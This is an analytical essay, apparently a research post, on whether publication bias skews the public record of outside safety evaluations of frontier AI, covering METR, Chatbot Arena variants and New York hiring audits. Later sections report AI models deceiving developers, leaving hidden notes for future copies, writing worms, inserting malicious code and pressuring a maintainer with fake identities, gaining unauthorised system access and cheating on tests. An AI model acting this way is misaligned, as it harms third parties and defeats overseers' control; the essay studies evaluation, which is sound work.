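METR also said that it had sometimes refrained from making an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor ..." to its main assessment. On its own, this is a good reason to leave a claim out. But METR gave the example while explaining how its relationships with companies had affected the work, and it didn't say whether it had cut flattering claims by the same standard. Applying the same standard to both would be scientific caution, but cutting weak criticisms while keeping weak compliments would be at least partly self-censorship.

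In a clearer case, METR tried not to invite conspicuous comparisons between the four companies on capabilities or safety. It may also have had scientific reasons, because the companies didn't all share the same information and a ranking could have rewarded the one that revealed least. But nobody seems to have demanded this, and METR again mentioned it alongside its need for good relations.

METR had little reason to invent an admission that makes its own report look less independent, so we can be fairly confident that the incentive had some effect. The admission is much weaker evidence of how large that effect was. METR stood by its claims and conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before the planned publication date, after which METR made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR also published the admission in a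 report on four companies whose help it would want again, which an evaluator thoroughly intimidated by developers would be unlikely to do.

### Pressure without a documented penalty

Other evidence is more general. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that outside assessors "may face implicit pressure" to avoid findings or disclosures that could endanger their access to future models. It adds that hostile press coverage of safety incidents could lead assessors to soften critical conclusions. The word "may" makes this a statement about incentives and not a report that anyone gave in. Still, the paper's long list of contributors includes people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who are in a good position to know. (The paper says that being listed as an author doesn't imply agreement with everything in it.)

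*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) warns more broadly, citing earlier research, that people who probe AI models risk losing access or receiving legal threats. This has led to calls for a "safe harbour", a promise that researchers won't be penalised for work done in good faith. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that assessments are more trustworthy when evaluators have no commercial or contractual ties to developers, but also that evaluators need developers' permission to assess their models. Evaluators of unreleased models can't fully avoid such ties, because they get permission by signing a contract.

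Neither warning about lost access includes a named case of a developer cutting off an evaluator for publishing an adverse report. A confirmed case would be much stronger evidence than statements about incentives. Apollo's dispute with OpenAI over the scope of its pilot is not such a case, because Apollo had not yet reported its findings from the pilot.

The lack of a named case of retaliation is only weak evidence that developers tolerate adverse findings. If evaluators withhold everything that would provoke a developer, the developer has nothing to punish. A developer could also punish an evaluator by not inviting it again, which outsiders wouldn't see. But if developers do retaliate, even cautious evaluators should sometimes misjudge the risk, publish something and lose access. The more adverse reports evaluators publish without obvious punishment, the less likely it is that developers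 routinely retaliate.

Interviews with evaluators could help, particularly if researchers asked about specific sentences that evaluators had cut. But researchers would have trouble protecting the people they interviewed. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of the most advanced models, with perhaps 15 to 20 at Apollo. In a group that small, a developer might recognise an anonymous evaluator from one detailed answer.

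### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on a developer's employees, who explain the company's systems and may know about undocumented problems. A dispute at OpenAI in 2026 raised doubts about how freely such employees can talk. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report of 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

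The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face hack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident independently. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. According to Korbak, OpenAI told him only in conversation that its reason was the way he had communicated with METR.

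The other two gave different accounts. Wang said OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked its IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models, and believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter published on 8 October, they denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied leaking to the press concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model.

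OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't disclose the details or link the dismissals to METR. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company punished the researchers for legitimately cooperating with an evaluator or for breaking a reasonable rule.

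The former employees warned that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture" at OpenAI. The dismissals could have this effect even if the company was right about all three. An engineer who doesn't know exactly what the three did can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and the easiest solution is to say less. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* lists self-censorship by employees as a significant limitation of such reviews. When employees hold back, the evaluator may never learn of a problem, so it has no finding to publish or withhold. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by explaining more precisely which rules the three broke, though it may have legal or privacy reasons not to.

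None of this shows that METR held anything back. ABC News reports that METR published its detailed account of the Hugging Face incident in late August, about a month before the dismissals became public. But evaluators might be more careful in future to protect the people who help them. For example, an evaluator might drop a finding because the developer could work out which engineer revealed it. That fits the definition of self-censorship, since the evaluator fears the developer's reaction. Most people would still think better of this motive than of an evaluator protecting its own access.

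The letter also said that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. The first had not happened by mid-November, when OpenAI included METR in its embedded programme. This counts somewhat against the idea that OpenAI punishes evaluators for unwelcome investigations. The second is harder to assess, because the programme was narrower than Altman had promised in September, but nothing public shows that the dismissals were the reason.

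### Why a developer may want a frank evaluator

Developers also have a reason not to punish evaluators for being frank, because a favourable report has little value if readers know that the evaluator would never have published an unfavourable one.

Suppose 30 of 100 models have a serious problem and an evaluator detects all 30. If it reports them all, its 70 favourable reports cover only sound models, and readers can trust them. If it hides half the problems, it issues 85 favourable reports, and 15 of those models (18%) have a serious problem. If it hides every problem, all 100 models receive favourable reports and 30% of them have a serious problem, the same share as before testing. A favourable report is therefore worth less to the developer of a sound model when evaluators are known to be lenient.

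Developers use outside evaluators' credibility when they need to defend themselves. In August 2026 OpenAI answered questions from a US congressman, Greg Casar, about security incidents involving its models. According to a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), OpenAI's answer cited independent assessments by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI would have had little reason to cite them if it expected Congress to regard the evaluators as its mouthpieces. Casar still called the response insufficient and complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for.

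In the access model, a developer's need for credible evaluators lowers Δ*p*. If Δ*p* falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the expected loss from publishing falls from 1.2 to 0.4, and the evaluator publishes the middling finding even if nobody would ever have exposed it for staying silent. Well-known evaluators such as METR get the most protection, because journalists would ask why a developer had dropped them. Journalists might never notice that a small firm hadn't been invited back, and even METR would find it hard to prove that a developer had narrowed a project out of annoyance.

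The argument also assumes that readers can tell frank evaluators from lenient ones. If they trust both equally, a developer gets the same credit from a lenient evaluator at less risk, which is why inflated ratings are more likely in the model by Bolton and colleagues when investors are trusting. A developer's need for credible evaluators is also least reliable as a protection when the evaluator has something serious to report, because a developer that has just learned of an adverse finding may care more about its upcoming launch than about how much readers will trust evaluators in two years.

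## Two cases where unpublished AI results were counted

The examples so far used invented counts of unpublished results because outsiders rarely know the real numbers. Researchers have come closer to counting them in two other areas of AI: a public ranking of chatbots and the bias audits that New York City requires for hiring software.

### Chatbot Arena and its private variants

Chatbot Arena is a website, launched in 2023, where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMArena, the organisation that runs it, uses the Bradley-Terry method to turn the votes into a score for each model, with more credit for beating strong opponents. The gap between two scores gives the expected win rate, so a model with a 100-point lead should beat the other about 64% of the time. Developers and journalists pay close attention to which model ranks first.

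Developers can enter unreleased models in LMArena under aliases. Users vote on them as usual, but it publishes scores only for models that become publicly available. A developer can therefore enter ten variants of a new model, release the one that scores highest, and never reveal the other nine scores.

The highest of several scores is usually too high, even if every vote is honest. Suppose a model's true score is 1200, but because votes are limited, each test gives either 1190 or 1210 with equal chance, for an average of 1200. A developer that tests two identical copies and publishes the higher score will report 1210 unless both come out low, which happens a quarter of the time, so its published score averages 1205.

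Real errors vary more than this. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score rises like this:

| Identical copies tested | Average of the highest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 |
| 2 | 1206 |
| 10 | 1215 |
| 27 | 1220 |
| 50 | 1222 |

A rival that tests one copy of a model with a true rating of 1210 will, on average, rank below the developer that tested ten copies of a model with a true rating of 1200.

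In practice the variants differ in quality, so some of the gain is real. Suppose their true scores vary around 1200 with a standard deviation of 20 points. The highest-scoring of ten variants then scores about 1234 on average, but its true score averages only about 1227. About 27 points of the gain come from finding a better model, and about 7 come from luck. Much of the argument about Chatbot Arena is over how much of the gain is luck.

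### How many variants, and how much inflation

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, estimated how many private variants each developer was testing. Between January and March 2025 they collected about 5,800 of the site's match-ups and recorded how the anonymous models identified themselves. They found 27 private variants from Meta, all in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate ranking for models that handle images, for a total of 43. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

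The researchers think these counts are too low because they didn't cover all of Arena's specialised rankings. The counts could also be too high, since a model can misidentify its developer. The more serious limitation is that the researchers never saw the private variants' scores, so they couldn't compare published and unpublished results.

They estimated the inflation by simulation instead. In the main text, testing 20 variants raises the best score by about 50 points, but in a summary box in the same version, testing only 10 raises it by about 100. These figures imply very different spreads in the variants' scores, with standard deviations of roughly 27 and 65 points respectively.

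LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, so the simulation showed nothing about the real site. It estimated the inflation at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new users vote. A rough check supports this estimate. If each variant gets 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard deviation of the error is about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical copies would score about 14 points too high. An 11-point lead means winning fewer than 52% of votes.

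But a few points can change a model's rank. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The organisers replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer that can pick the higher score still benefits from the noise. Two different variants of a larger model scored 38 points apart, with nine models between them, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

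The organisers also defend private testing as a way for developers to find their best model, which is a fair point as long as the developer releases the model that users voted for. Meta didn't do this in April 2025, when it took second place with an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation. The version that people could download placed far lower, and new votes for the experimental version would never have corrected this mismatch.

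Each side has an interest in the outcome. The researchers acknowledged that many of them worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the ranking. They said only a few preferred companies seemed to know that testing many variants was possible. LMArena said its policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to everyone, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025.

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. LMArena instead planned to state that developers may test several variants. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena would mark the score "provisional" until 2,000 people had voted after the release. This would correct for most of the luck in Meta's case, but Google's ten variants wouldn't have triggered the label. The plan also left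 the private scores unpublished. The version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* that appeared at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025 kept the researchers' count, although its abstract attributes the 27 variants to "one provider" rather than to Meta by name.

### New York's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to choose between job applicants, or between employees seeking promotion, to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. Employers must post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates that they use such a tool.

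The main measure is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it advances 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 45/60, or 0.75. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and warrants a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply by publishing a very low one. Someone might then sue the employer under other laws and use the audit as evidence.

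Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked how many employers had published audits or notices. In autumn 2023, 155 student investigators searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a keen applicant might. The researchers verified the findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed. In total, they obtained audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted audits.

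The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Wright and colleagues list seven explanations for a missing document. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have sent the notice by email or post, put the documents somewhere hard to find, or had an audit done and decided not to publish it.

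Employers have a lot of room to decide that a tool isn't covered. The law applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides a human's conclusion. Two employers could use identical software, and only the one that relies on it more heavily would need an audit. Outsiders can't see how much weight a manager gives to a score. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that the public can't tell whether an employer that publishes no audit is breaking the law.

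Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. If all 391 had answered in the same proportions, only about 45 would have thought it applied, and 18 posted audits would be a fairly respectable number. But those 26 chose to reply, and they judged for themselves whether the law covered them. If most of the 391 use covered tools, as one might guess from how common hiring software is, most are withholding audit results or haven't been audited.

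### What the auditors said

Of the 386 impact ratios in 13 distinct posted audit reports, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Only people who had seen unposted audits could say whether those results were typical. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts and practitioners, including auditors, between July 2023 and January 2024. Drawing on those interviews, Wright and colleagues report that several audit providers had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule.

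This is the most direct evidence that employers withheld completed audits, but it doesn't establish that the withheld results were worse. Wright and colleagues don't say how many clients withheld audits or what those audits found. The auditors' impression also isn't directly comparable to the published ratios. A tool violates the rule if any one group's ratio falls below 0.8, so nine low ratios could come from a single report or from several of the 13. The gap between what auditors see and what employers publish may therefore be smaller than it first appears.

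One audit can still be checked because other researchers saved a copy. An employer had posted the report, which showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, and took it down before the study began. The employer didn't answer when Wright and colleagues asked about it. It may have removed the report because it no longer used the tool in New York. Wright and colleagues conclude that their data are consistent with publication bias but don't prove it, which seems right.

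Some selection may happen before there is a final audit to withhold. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that some clients were "frugal" with their data at first and gave full access only after early results showed a problem. Bad results then get a second chance while good ones stand, as when a bond issuer turns to another agency after a poor rating. Another auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". (That auditor said they would never do it.)

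Audits have become somewhat easier to find since then, because researchers have collected them. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching and by November 2024 had found 116 audits in 44 reports. These included audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. The city kept no public collection of audits, and some employers and auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers had properly saved it.

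They also found that missing information about applicants could turn many apparent passes into failures. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.84, and it rejects another 20 people who didn't state their sex. If all 20 were women, the tool advanced 42 of 120 women, and the ratio is 0.70.

### Weak enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by answering complaints, but applicants can't easily complain about an audit they don't know exists. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement and called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account of the findings, the Comptroller's staff made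 test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence of how many employers comply.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential ones. If officials missed that many in posted audits, they were unlikely to discover audits that employers had withheld.

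The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It agreed to route complaints properly and, where appropriate, to ask for demonstrations of the tools. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's alert, describes a more aggressive department with a new commissioner, more money and more staff, though a general crackdown might not reach hiring software. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

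### How far this applies to dangerous-capability tests

Developers want high scores on Chatbot Arena but low ones on tests for dangerous capabilities, so choosing which results to publish would bias the scores on those tests downward. Suppose a model can complete 20% of the tasks in a hacking test, and the error in each run has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the developer publishes only the lowest of five results, the published score will average about 14%.

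Discarding the highest results also does more damage here than on Chatbot Arena. A single success shows that a model can complete a dangerous task, whereas a failure may only mean that the evaluator didn't find the right prompt. However, a lower score after retraining may reflect a safer model, just as some of the gain from choosing among Arena variants is real.

Outsiders would find it much harder to count unreported external evaluations than the results in these two cases. Meta's private variants had to appear on a public website to collect votes, so researchers could find them. An unannounced evaluation of a codenamed model leaves no such public record. Auditors in New York could describe their clients' behaviour anonymously, but so few evaluators test the most advanced models that they would be much easier to identify.

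The small number of evaluators also makes suppression harder to detect statistically. Singh and colleagues had data on 243 models, and Wright and colleagues had 386 impact ratios, but METR lists only 15 evaluation reports. Even if 30% of all findings are adverse and none are suppressed, a random sample of 15 would contain two to seven adverse findings about nine times in ten. Researchers therefore couldn't detect moderate suppression from the published total alone. They would need to know about particular missing reports, but a complete list of engagements would be short enough to check by hand.

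The three systems also differ in who decides what to publish. LMArena sets a single policy and could publish every private score by changing it. In New York the law requires publication, but employers decide whether the law covers them, and they control the websites where audits should appear. For dangerous-capability tests, each contract sets its own terms. Some of those terms are better than a hiring auditor's. METR has published reports over which companies had no editorial control, while a hiring auditor usually gives its report to a client and leaves the client to post it. But if employers withheld audits they were legally required to post, developers with no legal duty to publish could plausibly withhold test results too.

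The stakes are much higher too. A misleading chatbot ranking may lead someone to choose a slightly worse product, and a biased hiring tool can deny people jobs, but a hidden ability to help make a biological weapon could lead to many deaths. As in the access model, a more serious finding gives an evaluator more reason to publish but also more to lose, so the size of the bias in either case is a poor guide to its size in tests for such abilities. Meta and New York's employers also could not argue that publishing a chatbot's score or an impact ratio would help an attacker.

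## Whether the public record is skewed, and in which direction

Researchers could estimate what was missing from Chatbot Arena and from New York's hiring audits because the missing results had left some trace. Nobody has comparable figures for outside tests of the most advanced AI models. The claim that the public record of those tests is too reassuring therefore rests on an argument with four premises:

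1. Some findings never become public.
2. Whether a finding becomes public depends partly on what it shows.
3. This dependence favours developers, so adverse findings go missing more often than favourable ones.
4. Readers don't allow for the missing findings.

If all four are true, the public thinks better of the models than it would if it saw every result. If readers did correctly allow for the skew, the record could be skewed without misleading anyone.

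### Missing findings and missing evidence

Some findings never become public. METR wrote private reports for four companies before it published its pooled report, and AVERI gave its results on Gemini only to Google. Evaluators have also said that not every engagement ended in a complete public report.

But most of the known omissions are of evidence, not conclusions. METR kept its main claims in the *Frontier Risk Report* when companies removed supporting details, and it published its conclusion about the speed of Anthropic's research without most of the best evidence.

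The public record would be badly skewed only if whole verdicts were missing from it. There seems to be no documented case of a leading developer keeping secret an outside evaluator's judgement that its model was dangerous. This is only mildly reassuring, because such a case could easily have escaped notice. METR shares even the timetable for evaluating an unreleased model only with the researchers directly involved (METR, 2026).

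### Whether the result affects publication

There is good but indirect evidence that results affect what gets published, even if nobody is trying to avoid embarrassment. OpenAI's contract terms let an evaluator publish mainly about models that the company releases, and a bad test result is one reason not to release a version. METR has admitted leaving out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend. Anthropic redacted evidence that might help rivals speed up their research, and it would have had less to redact if METR had found no speed-up.

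Contrary evidence is hard to find in published reports. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. The three METR researchers made only minor changes in response to its comments and changed none of their conclusions during the company's review.

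This is to Anthropic's credit, but readers could only see such a statement in a review that Anthropic hadn't vetoed. If the company vetoed half of all reviews, every published review could still include the same statement. The statement is better evidence about redactions than about vetoes, because if Anthropic habitually cut criticism, METR would have to disclose this in some of the published reviews, at least where it was free to do so.

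Someone with access to all the findings could refute the premise of a skewed public record by showing that adverse findings were equally common among published and unpublished ones. An evaluator could make that comparison for its own work and publish only the two percentages.

### Adverse findings about developers that had granted access

The claim that selection favours developers has more evidence against it, because evaluators have published some very unwelcome findings about companies that gave them access.

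Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 included Apollo Research's advice against releasing an early version of the model, either to the public or inside the company. Apollo had found that this version engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. In some tests it fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-propagating computer worms, all to undermine its developers' intentions. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Anthropic changed the training and said that the released version didn't have these problems to the same degree.

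Under OpenAI's published terms, a finding like this could stay confidential indefinitely, because it concerns a checkpoint the developer never released. Anthropic published this one in the document that accompanied the product's launch.

METR has twice criticised Anthropic's account of the risk that AI will automate AI research. It found that the company's February 2026 risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR released its original review and an updated one, explained the differences in an appendix, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. In November METR judged that the August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic let this criticism stand, although it could have redacted the private figures behind it.

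In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran AI agents on two hacking challenges, with internet access and without the usual filters against misuse. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the technical paper the institute published, which reported 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts. Seven models took part, according to *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026). In the worst incident, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to approve the code. The institute knew of no resulting harm.

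Dunton (2026) notes in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not commercially available in the configurations the institute used. An outsider with an ordinary account therefore could not have made the institute's findings.

The public record also includes findings unwelcome to OpenAI. METR's *Updates* lists an October 2026 account of weaknesses in the company's system for monitoring its internal agents.

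### Why these cases don't give a rate

Developers don't suppress every adverse finding, since five are public (one from Apollo, one from the UK institute and three from METR). But we can't tell from these five how common partial suppression is, because we don't know how many adverse findings evaluators made in total. There could have been six or fifty, so finding a sixth public case would make little difference.

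The five are probably not typical adverse findings either. By the time Anthropic published Apollo's advice, it had retrained the model and could present the problem as largely solved. The UK institute's agents had attacked real people and organisations, who might have complained publicly if the institute had said nothing. METR's November review came two months after Anthropic's chief executive promised outside evaluators more access. A finding is more likely to stay private if the flaw hasn't been fixed, nobody outside has noticed any harm, and nobody has promised a report.

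Adverse findings can also be missing because nobody has discovered them yet. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems in three incidents. It had used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, but the agents missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic's staff came across these in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

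The public record lacked an adverse finding for seven months, though apparently nobody was hiding it. The finding emerged partly because an outside evaluator was about to look at the files, which suggests that outside access can improve a developer's own reporting even before the evaluator writes anything.

Evidence that unpublished findings are no worse than published ones would weaken the claim that selection favours developers. A rougher test is whether METR's reports became harsher when it no longer needed approval to publish. METR says that earlier arrangements required it to submit certain evaluation reports for review and approval, while the companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* had no right to approve the public text. That report contained alarming conclusions, but a change in tone would prove little because the models had also become more capable and METR was studying whole companies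 instead of single models.

It is plausible that the public record is skewed in developers' favour, but this has not yet been measured. Developers control most of the points at which an adverse finding can be kept from publication, and they usually have more to gain from favourable publicity. But the published cases show that they often accept the release of adverse findings, at least when the problem looks manageable.

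### Whether readers allow for the gaps

Many players in Jin, Luca and Martin's laboratory game trusted silence too much. Some readers of AI evaluations are warier. One commenter on METR's post announcing the *Frontier Risk Report* called the footnote on silent exits and redactions perhaps its most important part, and added, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August report moderately encouraging, but only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

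Missing evidence can make a reader more alarmed. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment of Anthropic and didn't see the unredacted text. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra started from METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and asked how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working.

Cotra reasons that capabilities depend on computing power and better methods, so if better methods alone account for the doubling, they must be arriving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates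 that the speed-up in labour is about ten times.

Cotra calls this figure very uncertain. It is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff gave in informal polls, although Brinsa reports that METR treated those polls as very loose evidence. Cotra also concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which goes further than METR's report. That conclusion may be wrong, but it shows that redacting most of METR's best evidence did not reassure Cotra.

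These are specialists, however, and most people learn about evaluations from much shorter accounts. To test whether ordinary readers allow for a developer's veto, researchers could show two groups the same favourable evaluation, tell only one group that the developer had a veto, and compare how far each group trusted the model. If the group that was told discounted the result sensibly, and news reports usually mentioned such vetoes, the premise would be wrong.

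Even a reader who suspects that adverse findings are missing has to guess how much to correct for them. In the worked example, a published adverse share of 19% corresponded to a true share of 30%. A reader who wrongly assumed that adverse findings were only a fifth as likely to be published as favourable ones would estimate the true share at 54%. The premise is probably right about casual readers. Specialists know that something is missing, but they may correct too little or too much.

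### Why dull results may go missing

Some critics worry that evaluations make AI look more dangerous than it is. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that evaluators have two incentives to look for dramatic capabilities. One is publicity. The press and social media reward news that a model can do something frightening, with little regard for how often it does so. Leicht writes that the headline "is almost as good with 1% as with 50%".

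The other incentive comes from developers. A company that claims to be close to human-level AI looks more credible if outsiders find that its model can plan and scheme. Leicht adds that developers can promote such findings through the access they give and the results they feature in system cards.

Funding may push in the same direction, because an evaluator that relies on donations from people who worry about AI has some reason to keep finding risks. Leicht points out that many prominent evaluators share funders with the groups that campaign for policies based on evaluations. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. During that period, METR published the *Frontier Risk Report* and OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, so donors may simply have thought the work was good and the need urgent.

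An evaluator with more work than staff will probably write up a test in which something happened before one in which nothing did. Leicht doesn't claim that evaluators leave dull results unpublished, but it is a small inference from what Leicht does claim.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of runs, and many evaluators each test it with 20 runs. About a third will see it misbehave at least once. If only those evaluators publish, the average rate in their reports will be 6%, three times the true rate. With 200 runs each, nearly all would see misbehaviour, and the published average would be almost exactly 2%. Researchers could therefore look for missing null results by checking whether small tests of a model report more misbehaviour than large ones. They would need to compare similar tests, since an evaluator with few runs may choose the scenarios most likely to provoke misbehaviour.

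News coverage favours the striking part of a finding. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story that ran on the day of METR's report, says in its summary line that Anthropic is developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". METR's estimate applied only to well-specified tasks. According to Brinsa, METR's team wasn't unanimous, and different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. A one-line summary has no room for every qualification, but most of those left out were reasons for less alarm.

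Dunton's article on the UK incident likewise appeared under a line saying that the models "went rogue". The institute reported 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts, so the public record does include the uneventful runs, of which there were at least 103.

Evaluators have also published reassuring results. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR determine that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The same review caught many cases of GPT-5 cheating. In November 2026, METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. These examples show that evaluators sometimes publish null results, but they can't show how often, and the same is true of the published adverse findings.

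### Alarming findings that developers may welcome

The two views are easier to reconcile if we distinguish findings that alarm the public from findings that a developer would rather hide. According to Cotra, Anthropic stated in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. People worried about AI will find that frightening, but an investor may take it as a sign that the company is pulling ahead. A finding that a company's monitoring is easy to fool is unlikely to attract investors.

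Developers' influence could therefore make the record too alarming about what models can do and too reassuring about how well companies control them. If so, counting alarming reports would not show which way the record is skewed, because developers were happy to see some of them published.

The direction of the skew probably also depends on whether the developer has released the model. Before release, the developer can report favourable results in the system card, while evaluators often need its agreement to publish adverse ones. After release, critics need no permission and have little reason to write up failed attacks. The record is therefore more likely to be too reassuring about unreleased models and internal practice, which outsiders are least able to check, and too alarming about released models.

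### What outsiders don't test

Both arguments concern results that exist. The larger distortion may come from which developers, models and risks outsiders test in the first place.

The best survey of such gaps, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, covers seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the treatment of the workers who label data and moderate content. It draws on 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders.

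Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously than developers did. But only developers can report authoritatively on where their data came from, how they treat content moderators and what their infrastructure costs. According to interviews, developers give these disclosures low priority unless they help a product win customers or satisfy a legal requirement. Developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact was also declining.

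Coverage was therefore poor where outsiders couldn't do the work themselves. The same could well be true of dangerous capabilities, since outsiders can't test an unreleased model without help. The research doesn't show whether this is so, because it left out reports by evaluators such as METR, Apollo and the UK institute, which focus on other risks. It may also be biased toward tests that found something, because the outside evaluations it included were mainly peer-reviewed papers, and a test that finds nothing may be harder to get through peer review.

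METR's work at Anthropic shows that coverage can have gaps even when no one suppresses results. METR saw internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models, but Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to try those models itself. One of the most thorough outside assessments of a developer therefore includes no outside test of that developer's newest models. Brinsa also points out that a model can already be helping to build its successor while the public record still ends with the previous generation.

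Gaps in coverage almost certainly affect more models than suppression does. A suppressed report removes one engagement from the record, while a developer that never admits evaluators keeps out every result they might have obtained. A gap doesn't by itself skew the record in a particular direction, since some untested models are weak and fairly harmless, and others may belong to companies that prefer not to have outsiders look. The companies that invite evaluators seem likely to be more careful than the rest, though nobody can check this without testing the others. If they are more careful, readers who judge the whole industry by them will be too reassured.

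### METR's list as a small dataset

METR's list of evaluation reports gives a rough measure of how uneven coverage is. METR marks each of the 15 reports either as a partnership with a developer or as having no company involvement. As of November 2026, they break down like this:

| Developer | Partnership reports | Reports with no company involvement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 0 |
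| DeepSeek | 0 | 3 |
| Qwen | 0 | 1 |
| Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI | 0 | 0 |

(The columns add up to more than 15 because two partnership reports cover both OpenAI and Anthropic, and one independent report covers both DeepSeek and Qwen.)

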